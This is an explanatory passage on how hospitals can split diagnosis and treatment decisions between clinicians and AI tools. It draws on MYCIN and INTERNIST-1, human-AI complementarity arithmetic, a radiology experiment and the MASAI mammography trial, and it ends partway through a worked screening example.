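# Dividing diagnosis and treatment decisions between clinicians and AI tools

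## Clinical decisions, AI tools and the roles a tool can take

Clinicians diagnose patients and decide how to treat them. Software has helped with both tasks since the 1970s, and AI tools now read heart tracings, mark up scans and answer doctors' typed questions about cases. A hospital or clinic that adopts such a tool has to decide which tasks the tool does, which the clinician keeps, and who is responsible for the result. These decisions depend largely on where in a patient's care the tool is used, so this section first describes the steps of that care.

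### One patient from history to follow-up

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and breathlessness. The clinician starts with her history, asking what happened and clarifying her answers. She says the pain is sharp, started this morning and gets worse when she breathes in. When the clinician asks about the past month, the patient mentions a knee operation.

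Taking a history is harder than filling in a form because patients' words can be ambiguous. Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, gives an example in The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question*, which The New York Times first ran in 2026. A patient woke up "dizzy" with a "dead" arm. Dizzy can mean faint, or it can mean that the room is spinning, and a dead arm can be numb or weak. The clinician has to find out which the patient means to know whether to suspect a stroke. Schwamm says an AI program has only the data someone gives it. That is a little too strong, since the same article describes a bot that questions patients directly, but the bot cannot prick an arm with a pin to see whether the patient feels it.

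The clinician uses the history and a physical examination to form a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. The list might start with pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), followed by heart attack, pneumonia and strained chest muscle. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes clinicians refining this list as information comes in, and advises them to share both the list and their uncertainty with the patient.

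The next step is testing. Endovascular Today's *AHA/ACC Issue First Acute PE Guidelines With New Clinical Classification System* summarises a 2026 guideline from American cardiologists for suspected lung clots. The clinician first estimates the probability of a clot from risk factors such as recent surgery, cancer or long immobility. If it is below 50%, the patient gets a D-dimer test, which detects fragments of broken-down clots in the blood, and has a scan only if the result is high. If it is above 50%, a scan is warranted whatever the D-dimer result. Suppose the clinician estimates a 40% probability for this woman. Her D-dimer is high and a CT scan of the lung arteries shows a clot, which leaves one diagnosis on the list.

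For patients who can take them, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) recommends the newer blood thinners, direct oral anticoagulants, over older drugs such as warfarin. Whether she stays in hospital depends on severity, which the guideline grades from A to E. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), patients without symptoms can go home from the emergency room, and patients with symptoms but low severity can generally leave early. Patients with higher grades need to stay in hospital. RT Magazine reports that follow-up consists of a visit within a week of discharge and at least a year of monitoring for lasting damage from the clot.

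### Why a diagnosis can be checked and a plan often cannot

Management is every decision a clinician makes about a patient other than naming the disease, including decisions about tests, drugs, referral, follow-up and watchful waiting. Choosing a CT scan therefore counts as management, even though the scan's purpose is diagnosis.

Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) distinguish diagnosis from management in *Management Reasoning*. Diagnosis is mostly classification, and someone can usually establish later whether the label was right. Management tends to have several reasonable answers, and it changes over time. A patient's wishes should not influence the diagnosis, but they are nearly always relevant to the plan. This woman either has a clot or doesn't, but whether she should go home tonight also depends on who is at home, whether a pharmacy is open, and how much she fears a bleed compared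 with a night on a ward.

Some diagnoses are never checked, because the symptoms go away unexplained or because the only test is to treat and see whether the patient improves. But the asymmetry between diagnosis and treatment remains, and a treatment plan can fail even when the diagnosis is right. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* describes a woman with badly controlled diabetes for whom all the biomedical evidence favours several insulin injections a day, but she lives alone and cannot inject herself because of severe arthritis in her hands. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) found the same kind of failure in ten videos of staged consultations. In one of the worst, the doctor fluently explained the reason for treatment, recommended a drug, listed its side effects and arranged follow-up, but the patient never got to speak.

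An experiment from the 1970s measured the difference. MYCIN was a program built at Stanford to advise doctors on drugs for serious infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten vignettes, which are written patient cases used to test clinicians or programs outside real care. All ten came from the records of real patients with meningitis. Seven Stanford physicians, five of them faculty specialists, and a medical student prescribed for the same cases, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who wrote them or that some came from a computer.

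The prescriptions were judged in two ways. The first was whether the drugs would have worked against the cause of each infection, which doctors had eventually identified. MYCIN, three of the five faculty specialists and the treating doctors never missed a treatable germ. The second was the opinion of expert raters, who found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The average for the five specialists was 55.5%, so the raters rejected nearly half of what other experts prescribed. The specialists ranked differently on the two measures. The one with the best ratings missed a germ in one case, and the one with the worst ratings missed none. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the raters chose penicillin. The other four raters wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone unacceptable.

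Yu and colleagues used only ten cases and chose hard ones, on which they expected more disagreement than on routine cases. Still, a claim that a tool gives "correct" treatment advice usually means that it agreed with a particular panel of clinicians, and another panel might have judged that advice differently.

### Two kinds of tool, and how to score the simpler one

A predictive tool is software trained to answer one narrow question with a score, a label or a mark on an image. One example is software that reads an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Schwamm says such software can detect heart conditions that would ordinarily take an expensive ultrasound to find, using patterns that cardiologists can't see.

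A generative system is a large language model (a program that learns to generate text from a great many examples), or a product built on one, that answers open-ended questions in free text. Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, uses a chatbot to rehearse hard conversations, such as one about whether to give a dying patient a feeding tube. Given a description of the woman with chest pain, the same chatbot would also write a differential diagnosis, a treatment plan or a letter to her insurer. Handling so many kinds of request makes it useful but also much harder to test.

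The main measures of accuracy for a predictive tool with a yes-or-no answer are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 people come in breathless and 10 of them have a lung clot. If a tool flags 9 of those 10, its sensitivity is 90%. If it doesn't flag 72 of the 90 people without a clot, its specificity is 80%, and the other 18 are false alarms.

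That makes 27 flagged patients, of whom 9 have a clot, so a flag from a tool with "90% sensitivity" is right one time in three. Among 1,000 people of whom only 10 have a clot, the same tool would still catch 9, but it would raise 198 false alarms, and about one flag in 23 would be right. A hospital buying a tool therefore needs to know how common the disease is among the people it will scan, as well as the two percentages.

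The two numbers also trade off against each other. Most predictive tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the tool flags a patient. A lower cut-off might catch the tenth clot but add another dozen false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary scan, which is again a management question.

### Six roles, from least to most authority

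The same software can take very different roles in a patient's care. The table describes six, using the woman with chest pain as the example.

| Role | What the tool does | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Lists the typical signs of a lung clot, or what the guideline recommends | Makes every judgment about her |
| Criticising the clinician's plan | Takes the clinician's diagnosis of pneumonia and lists the findings that it leaves unexplained | Forms the diagnosis first, then decides whether the criticism matters |
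| Proposing an answer | Returns a ranked differential diagnosis, or suggests a drug | Accepts, changes or rejects it |
| Second reader | Judges her CT scan independently, so that someone can compare its reading with the radiologist's | Reads the scan too, and settles any disagreement |
| Sorting cases | Moves her scan up the queue, or routes her to a nurse instead of a specialist | Handles the cases that arrive, in the order they arrive |
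| Autonomous use | Reads the scan as clear, and she goes home | Nothing on her case; sets limits beforehand and audits afterwards |

A tool that acts as a second reader ranks above one that proposes an answer. A clinician can dismiss a proposed answer, but a disagreement between two readings has to be resolved through a procedure, which gives the tool's reading some weight.

The most important distinction for safety is whether a role includes clinician review, in which a clinician looks at the tool's output on a case and can change it before it affects the patient. The first four roles all leave room for review, but sorting may not. John Pandolfino, a reflux specialist at Northwestern University whom The New York Times interviewed for the same article, built a bot that questions people who want an appointment. Those whose symptoms suggest something serious see a clinician right away, and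 the rest get a call within a week from a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. People still treat the patients, but the bot has already determined who waits. An arrangement is called deferral when a rule lets the tool settle some cases outright and pass the rest to a clinician.

In autonomous use, a tool's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a dispute over whether tools should have that authority at all.

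The table ranks roles by formal authority, which can differ from influence. If a clinician at the end of a long shift accepts every answer the tool proposes, the tool is close to deciding alone, whatever role it has under hospital policy.

### From the "Greek Oracle" to the toolkit

The first well-known programs were built to propose an answer. MYCIN held a list of 120 organisms and a set of if-then rules. It started from the conclusion it had to reach, looked up the rules that could support it, asked the doctor for the facts those rules required, and recommended drugs to cover the organisms for which it had enough evidence. Its builders modelled this process on a call to a specialist, as they explain in *Major Lessons from This Work*. They planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. In 1978 they retired its infectious disease knowledge base, despite its good results on paper.

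INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program that Jack Myers and Harry Pople began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Miller (2010), who joined the project as a medical student, describes it in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. For each disease, the team read 50 to 250 articles and gave every finding two numbers. The "frequency" was a rough measure of sensitivity, or how often patients with the disease have the finding. The "evoking strength" was how strongly the finding points to the disease. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis scores 4 out of 5 on frequency and 0 on evoking strength, because most patients with the disease have a fever, but so do many people without it.

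A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of some 5,000 findings, type them in, and watch while the program worked towards its conclusion. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that this ambitious model, in which the doctor presents a case and waits for an answer, was part of the reason so few doctors had taken up diagnostic programs. Miller later wrote that the main reason for dropping the model was that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case gets difficult. They are stuck on some part of it, and the program should help with that part while they go on reasoning. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, the two wanted to replace the model with a far more interactive one that kept the user in control.

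They built it as Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, using the same store of knowledge. At its simplest, it was an electronic textbook that answered questions such as which diseases resemble gout. Given fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it ranked 135 possible diagnoses, with an infection of the heart's lining first. It could also critique a diagnosis that a doctor suspected, by listing the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and what to look for next. The full consultation was still available, but most of these functions took seconds or minutes.

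The critique deserves some caution as a historical account, because Miller and Masarie were judging their own program and its slow uptake also had more mundane causes. Running a case on INTERNIST-1 directly, for example, required an account at a grant-funded computing facility at Stanford. Even after the redesign, Miller (1994) conceded in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use. A present-day generative system accepts a pasted clinical note and replies in seconds. This speed resolves the complaint about the lost hour, but not the complaint that an oracle wastes what the clinician already knows.

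### What physicians use AI for in 2026

The best current figures for the United States come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. The survey and the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), both report that 81% use AI professionally. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered that question, however, 72% named at least one use, and the other 9% counted as users were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The 72% is the figure to compare with 38% in 2023, though the comparison is rough because the association lengthened its list of uses and began to count partly completed questionnaires.

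Physicians use AI mostly for paperwork and reading. Of all respondents, including physicians who use no AI, 39% use it to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. The share is 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, 28% for billing codes and visit notes, and 28% for chart summaries. For assistive diagnosis it is 17%, up from 12%. Use for diagnosis may soon grow, since 45% of physicians who considered it relevant to their practice already used AI for it or expected to by the end of the year.

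The figures show less about treatment, because none of the most common uses is choosing a treatment. The nearest is the item on care plans, which also covers discharge instructions and notes, so a physician who has AI tidy up her own plan would tick the same box as one who asks it for a plan. eMarketer's summary calls this item "treatment plans", which overstates what the survey measured. Using AI to summarize research can also be part of choosing a treatment, since a doctor who looks up the standard of care is often about to prescribe. The 17% figure for diagnosis is also ambiguous, because physicians reported only whether they used AI for it, not whether they saw its answer before or after making up their own minds.

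## Working out whether clinician and tool together will beat either alone

Many people expect a clinician and an AI tool together to diagnose better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or sometimes synergy. It requires that the clinician and the tool make mistakes on different cases, and that someone can tell which of them is right when they disagree.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

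Suppose a clinician and a predictive tool judge the same 1,000 scans separately, and someone later establishes the right answer for each. The counts here are invented.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 680 | 70 | 750 |
| Clinician wrong | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The clinician alone gets 750 of the 1,000 scans right, and the tool alone gets 850. Both are wrong on 80 scans, so together they can get at most 920 right, and only if the clinician chooses the correct answer in all 240 disagreements.

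That ceiling depends on how many scans both the clinician and the tool misread, which cannot be calculated from their scores of 750 and 850. If the clinician also misread all 150 of the scans that the tool got wrong, the ceiling would be 850, and the clinician could not correct any of the tool's errors. If the clinician read all 150 correctly, the ceiling would be 1,000. If the errors were independent, both would misread about 38 scans. The example has 80, because both are likely to misread a blurred scan or one from an unusual patient.

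Real clinicians settle some disagreements wrongly. Let *a* be the share of the 170 cases in which the clinician accepts the tool's correct advice, and *b* the share of the 70 cases in which she keeps her own correct view. Then:

pair's score = 680 + 170*a* + 70*b*

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the pair scores 680 + 102 + 56 = 838, which is 88 more than the clinician alone and 12 fewer than the tool alone. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.7, it scores 680 + 136 + 49 = 865, which beats both. The second clinician accepts bad advice more often than the first, but her pair does better because the tool is right in most of the disagreements.

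Compared with the tool alone, the clinician corrects 70*b* wrong answers and overrides 170(1 − *a*) right ones. The first clinician corrects 56 and overrides 68, while the second corrects 49 and overrides 34. A clinician who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score 800, halfway between her solo score of 750 and the tool's 850. Following the tool in some other fixed share of disagreements, chosen at random, would also put her between those two scores. To beat the tool, she has to accept its advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong, by a wide enough margin that she corrects more wrong answers than she overrides right ones.

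Clinicians show automation bias when they accept a wrong output they would otherwise have rejected, or when they rely on the tool and miss what it missed. Hospitals worry about this for good reason, but in this example rejecting correct advice can do more damage, because there are 170 chances to reject correct advice and only 70 to accept wrong advice.

The formula assumes that the clinician sticks with any answer she and the tool share, so the pair keeps all 680 cases and recovers none of the 80. But a clinician who argues a case through with a generative system may arrive at an answer that neither had at first, so the pair could exceed 920. The formula also assumes that she forms the same opinion beside the tool as she would alone. If she sees the tool's mark first, she may never look properly at the rest of the scan, and the figure of 750 would no longer apply.

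It also counts every error the same. If the 70 cases that only the clinician gets right are mostly lung clots the tool missed, and the 170 that only the tool gets right are mostly her false alarms, a hospital could sensibly prefer the pair, which scores 838, to the tool alone, which scores 850.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that directly test for complementarity. They searched three databases for studies from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept only those that reported how well the human did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments tried several arrangements or scored performance in several ways.

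The researchers put these different studies on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The pair that scored 838 in the example shows the same pattern. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because there were signs in the data that studies were more likely to be published if AI helped people.

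Which of these results matters to a hospital depends on its options. If the law or its own policy forbids autonomous use of the tool, the gain over the clinician alone is what matters. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about settings where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

The results behind the average also differed sharply depending on which partner was better alone. When the human was better, the pair beat both partners (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection tested different tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either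 alone.

In over 95% of the arrangements, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That may be true, but a simpler explanation, which needs no difference in judgment, is that leaning towards your own opinion loses few cases if you are usually right when you and the tool disagree. If we swap the two kinds of disagreement in the example, so that only the clinician is right on 170 cases and only the tool on 70, the clinician scores 850 and the tool 750. If this clinician has the same habits as the first, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the pair scores 680 + 42 + 136 = 858 and beats both.

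The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose among set options or gave a number, pairs did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, which called for open-ended output such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, and a gain there is unproven because the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can take over. Calling a scan positive or negative is a decision task, drafting a discharge letter is a creation task, and a treatment plan has some of both.

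In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on particular features of a patient. The system then produced the assessment and was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI assigned each image to itself or a person, depending on which was more likely to be right. This approach was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were worse than what people wrote unaided. Three experiments are too few for a firm conclusion, but in the first two, people didn't have to decide whether to believe the AI about a case they were also judging.

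Little of this evidence is medical. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, reports that "at least 20" of the 106 experiments were. The results also varied widely. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 comparisons favoured the pair over the better partner alone, so the negative average is a poor predictor of the result in any particular clinic.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for, screen and extract data from 420 peer-reviewed papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier collection. Pairs again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Experiments with some division of labour had better results on both measures. The researchers checked only 30 papers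 themselves at each stage of the automated work, so individual figures may contain errors, but the overall pattern held with newer and more capable systems. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI did alone, so the other 397 can show whether AI helped people but not whether people improved on the AI's own performance.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good tool

Averages across experiments can't explain why a skilled person fails to benefit from good advice. To look for the reason, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The tool, a 2019 algorithm called CheXpert, used only the image to give a probability for each of several findings. Radiologists normally also have information about the patient, such as the treating doctor's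 notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the clinical history, with the tool's probabilities, and with both. Most (159) never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read each patient's X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 read their cases first without the tool and then with it. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

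As with MYCIN, the standard of correctness was expert opinion, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. They read the same cases, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. Agarwal and colleagues tried several other ways of setting the standard, and the main results held.

The tool alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a statistically ideal combination of its probability with a radiologist's own reading would have scored 0.88. The radiologists' readings therefore contained information that the tool's probabilities lacked, and combining the two could have improved on the tool alone, though not by much. Giving the radiologists the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's answer by 4%,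 but giving them the tool's probabilities brought no significant improvement, and readings took about 4% longer.

Seeing the tool's probabilities moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the tool's. Their readings improved when the tool gave a finding a probability near zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out. This is hard to explain if the radiologists used the information rationally, because a radiologist who knew how informative a mid-range probability was could have disregarded it.

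Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is that radiologists gave the tool too little weight relative to their own opinion. The researchers modelled a radiologist's final odds as a weighted combination of her prior odds and the tool's evidence. In the best-fitting model, her own opinion had a weight of 0.88 and the tool's evidence 0.26. Suppose she gives a finding a 50% probability, and the tool's output, taken at face value, should multiply the odds by eight. Giving that evidence full weight would raise her probability to 89%, but a weight of 0.26 raises it to only about 63%.

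Giving the tool too little weight would only make it less useful than it could be, not make readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the worse readings to a second mistake: the radiologists treated the tool's output as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a certain finding, and the tool gives this patient a probability of 30%. To someone who knows nothing else, 30% is a reason to be more suspicious. But the radiologist has already seen the faint shadow that raised the tool's figure, and has put the probability at 50% because of it. For her, the tool's lower figure may well be a reason to be less suspicious. If she treats it as further evidence for the finding, she counts the shadow twice and adjusts her estimate in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that anyone who ignored the overlap would do this in 22.5% of readings.

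The researchers inferred the double counting from a statistical model fitted to the radiologists' answers and did not observe it directly. But only the model with both mistakes, among those they compared, reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. Low effort is an unlikely alternative explanation, since paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants performed about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

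The tool's effect varied a good deal between radiologists, and about 48% of them improved with it. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. That fits the arithmetic, since a clinician who misjudges her own accuracy will struggle to know when to defer to the tool.

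If radiologists are bad at combining the tool's evidence with their own, a hospital might do better not to ask them to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which X-rays should go to the tool alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with the tool. They based this on the tool's probability, a cost of about $10 for each human reading and a range of costs for a missed finding. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area that can indicate pneumonia, nearly all cases should go to the tool alone if a miss costs less than $100. If misses are very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the tool's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the tool.

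The calculation treats one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. But a radiologist who knows that the easy X-rays have gone elsewhere may read the remaining ones differently. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI. Agarwal and Moehring return to the design problem with Alexander Wolitzky in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025).

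### Recent tests in medicine

Medical reviews since 2025 have found a similar shortfall, with more uncertainty. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with large language models. In the studies that compared the clinician, the model and the pair, the pair did not consistently beat the model alone. The review describes the evidence as preliminary and highly dependent on context, and calls for trials in several hospitals under real working conditions. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports the argument that a physician's review tends to worsen the results of a tool that is reliably better than the physician. The medical reference service epocrates cites median diagnostic reasoning scores of 92%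 for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it.

These studies mostly show how clinicians use a tool as it is given to them. *AutoAnalysis* and the radiology experiment do not establish how much practice would help, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should build learning into their experiments and test its effect. In the example, *a* and *b* might rise if clinicians regularly found out which of their disagreements with the tool they had got wrong. Few clinics provide this feedback by default, because someone has to follow up each disputed case.

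### What to measure before dividing the work

A hospital can fill in the four cells of the table from its own past cases if it has a reliable record of the correct answer for each one. It needs the clinicians' answers without the tool, the tool's answers on the same cases, and the clinicians' answers with the tool. It can then match the first two sets case by case to see where the errors overlap. Two overall accuracy figures, often all that a vendor's brochure contains, aren't enough to work out this overlap.

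If clinicians read each case unaided and then immediately again with the tool, the hospital can't separate the tool's effect from the benefit of a second look. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between sessions, which seems to have worked, since radiologists' answers showed no sign of being drawn towards predictions they had seen in an earlier session. A hospital with enough clinicians can avoid the problem by giving the aided and unaided readings to different people, but it then needs more cases to allow for differences in skill.

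If the ceiling is barely above the better partner's score, the two are failing on the same cases, and training clinicians to use the tool will gain little. The hospital might as well choose between the clinician and the tool on cost, safety and what the law allows. If the ceiling is well above that score and the pair falls short of it, the hospital should look at *a* and *b* separately. A low *a* means that clinicians are rejecting good advice, and a low *b* means that they are following bad advice. A warning against over-reliance would help with a low *b* but make a low *a* worse.

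Small pilots are unreliable for this purpose, even when their overall accuracy figures look solid. In a pilot of 100 cases with the same proportions as the example, the clinician would be right and the tool wrong in only seven. A different outcome in one of those seven would change *b* by 14 percentage points. The hospital may therefore need many hundreds of cases to collect enough disagreements, and it should record whether the error in each disagreement was a missed disease or a false alarm.

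## Sharing cases with a narrow predictive tool

The radiologists in the Stanford X-ray experiment gained nothing from a good tool, apparently because they weighed its probabilities badly against their own readings. A hospital can rely less on that judgment by deciding in advance how much human attention each patient gets. This is possible because a predictive tool scores every patient on the same question, so the hospital can rank patients by score and set the amount of attention for each part of the ranking. The hospital can later check that rule against biopsies and follow-up.

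Much of the best evidence on such rules comes from breast screening, in which radiologists read X-rays (mammograms) of women without symptoms. European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests. Only about 5 in 1,000 of the women screened turn out to have cancer. Cancers found after a clear result and before the next screening are called interval cancers. Their rate is a standard measure of what screening missed, though some grow so fast that nobody could have seen them earlier.

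### Adding a mark or another reader

In the simplest design, the software marks suspicious spots and the clinician decides what to do about them. The clinician still examines everything, so marks may improve accuracy but save little work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two trials of marks that appear during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the first, with 685 patients, marks raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the second, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether marks reduced bowel cancer, and the extra growths found in the first were mostly under 10 mm. Wrong marks can mislead clinicians, and endoscopists who get used to marks may become worse at working without them.

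A tool that reads scans separately will sometimes disagree with the radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, the radiologists didn't see the tool's results, and any scan the tool scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had picked it out, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist plus the tool found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

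Whether a tool finds more cancers or saves work depends partly on where a programme places it in the workflow. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, the report of the GEMINI study, compares several positions. When added to the usual process as an extra reader, the tool found additional cancers, but recalls rose by 11.3% and workload by 6%. The researchers also modelled replacing the second radiologist with the tool on some scans. One version would have saved 44% of the workload but missed one cancer that double reading had found. A more cautious version would have saved 37% and missed none.

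### Sorting scans in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested sorting on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women in southwest Sweden took part. After each woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned her to ordinary double reading or to a new arrangement in which the tool's score determined whether one radiologist or two read the scan. The women were not told which group they were in.

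*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for assigning scans to one or two radiologists. The tool, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists were instructed to read the scan before switching the marks on, and to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

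Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that they deliberately showed the radiologists the score from the start, to make use of the bias it creates. A low score should make a radiologist slower to recall a healthy woman, and a high score should make her less likely to overlook a cancer. The radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scores were in the top 1%.

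*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The table combines them with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues.

| | Sorting and marks | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
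| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With 44% fewer readings, the radiologists found 29% more cancers and raised almost no extra false alarms. For interval cancers, the ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers narrowly met their goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but they did not show a decrease, because the interval includes 1. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites a 12% reduction but adds that it was not significant.

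The new arrangement found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the last row work out to only about 11 fewer interval cancers, those found between screenings (about 82 against 93). Even allowing for chance, most of the extra cancers probably would not have become apparent within two years. Radiologists might have found many of them at the next screening, when the cancers would have been larger. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment she did not need, a harm known as overdiagnosis.

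The types of cancer found offer some reassurance. Most of the increase was in invasive cancers of up to 20 mm (226 in the group with the tool and 168 in the other). The group with the tool also had more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue (68 against 45), but no more of the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless. Sensitivity was higher with the tool (80.5% against 73.8%), but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because finding more harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

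MASAI also changed several things at once. The radiologists had scores, marks and fewer scans to read twice, so the trial can't show which of these led to the detection of more cancers. Its results come from 16 radiologists, one tool and one make of X-ray machine.

A 44% cut in readings would reduce radiologists' total work by less than 44%. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms* found that halving the number of screening reads at Norwegian breast centres would have only a low to moderate effect on total workload. Each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the same radiologists also examine women with symptoms.

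### What happens when the threshold moves

An invented example separates the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. Reading every scan twice takes 20,000 readings. With the tool, 9,000 scans get a low score and are read once, and 1,000 get a high score and are read twice, for a total of 11,000 readings. Eight of the 60 cancers are in the low-score group. One reader finds 80% of cancers, and two find 88%.

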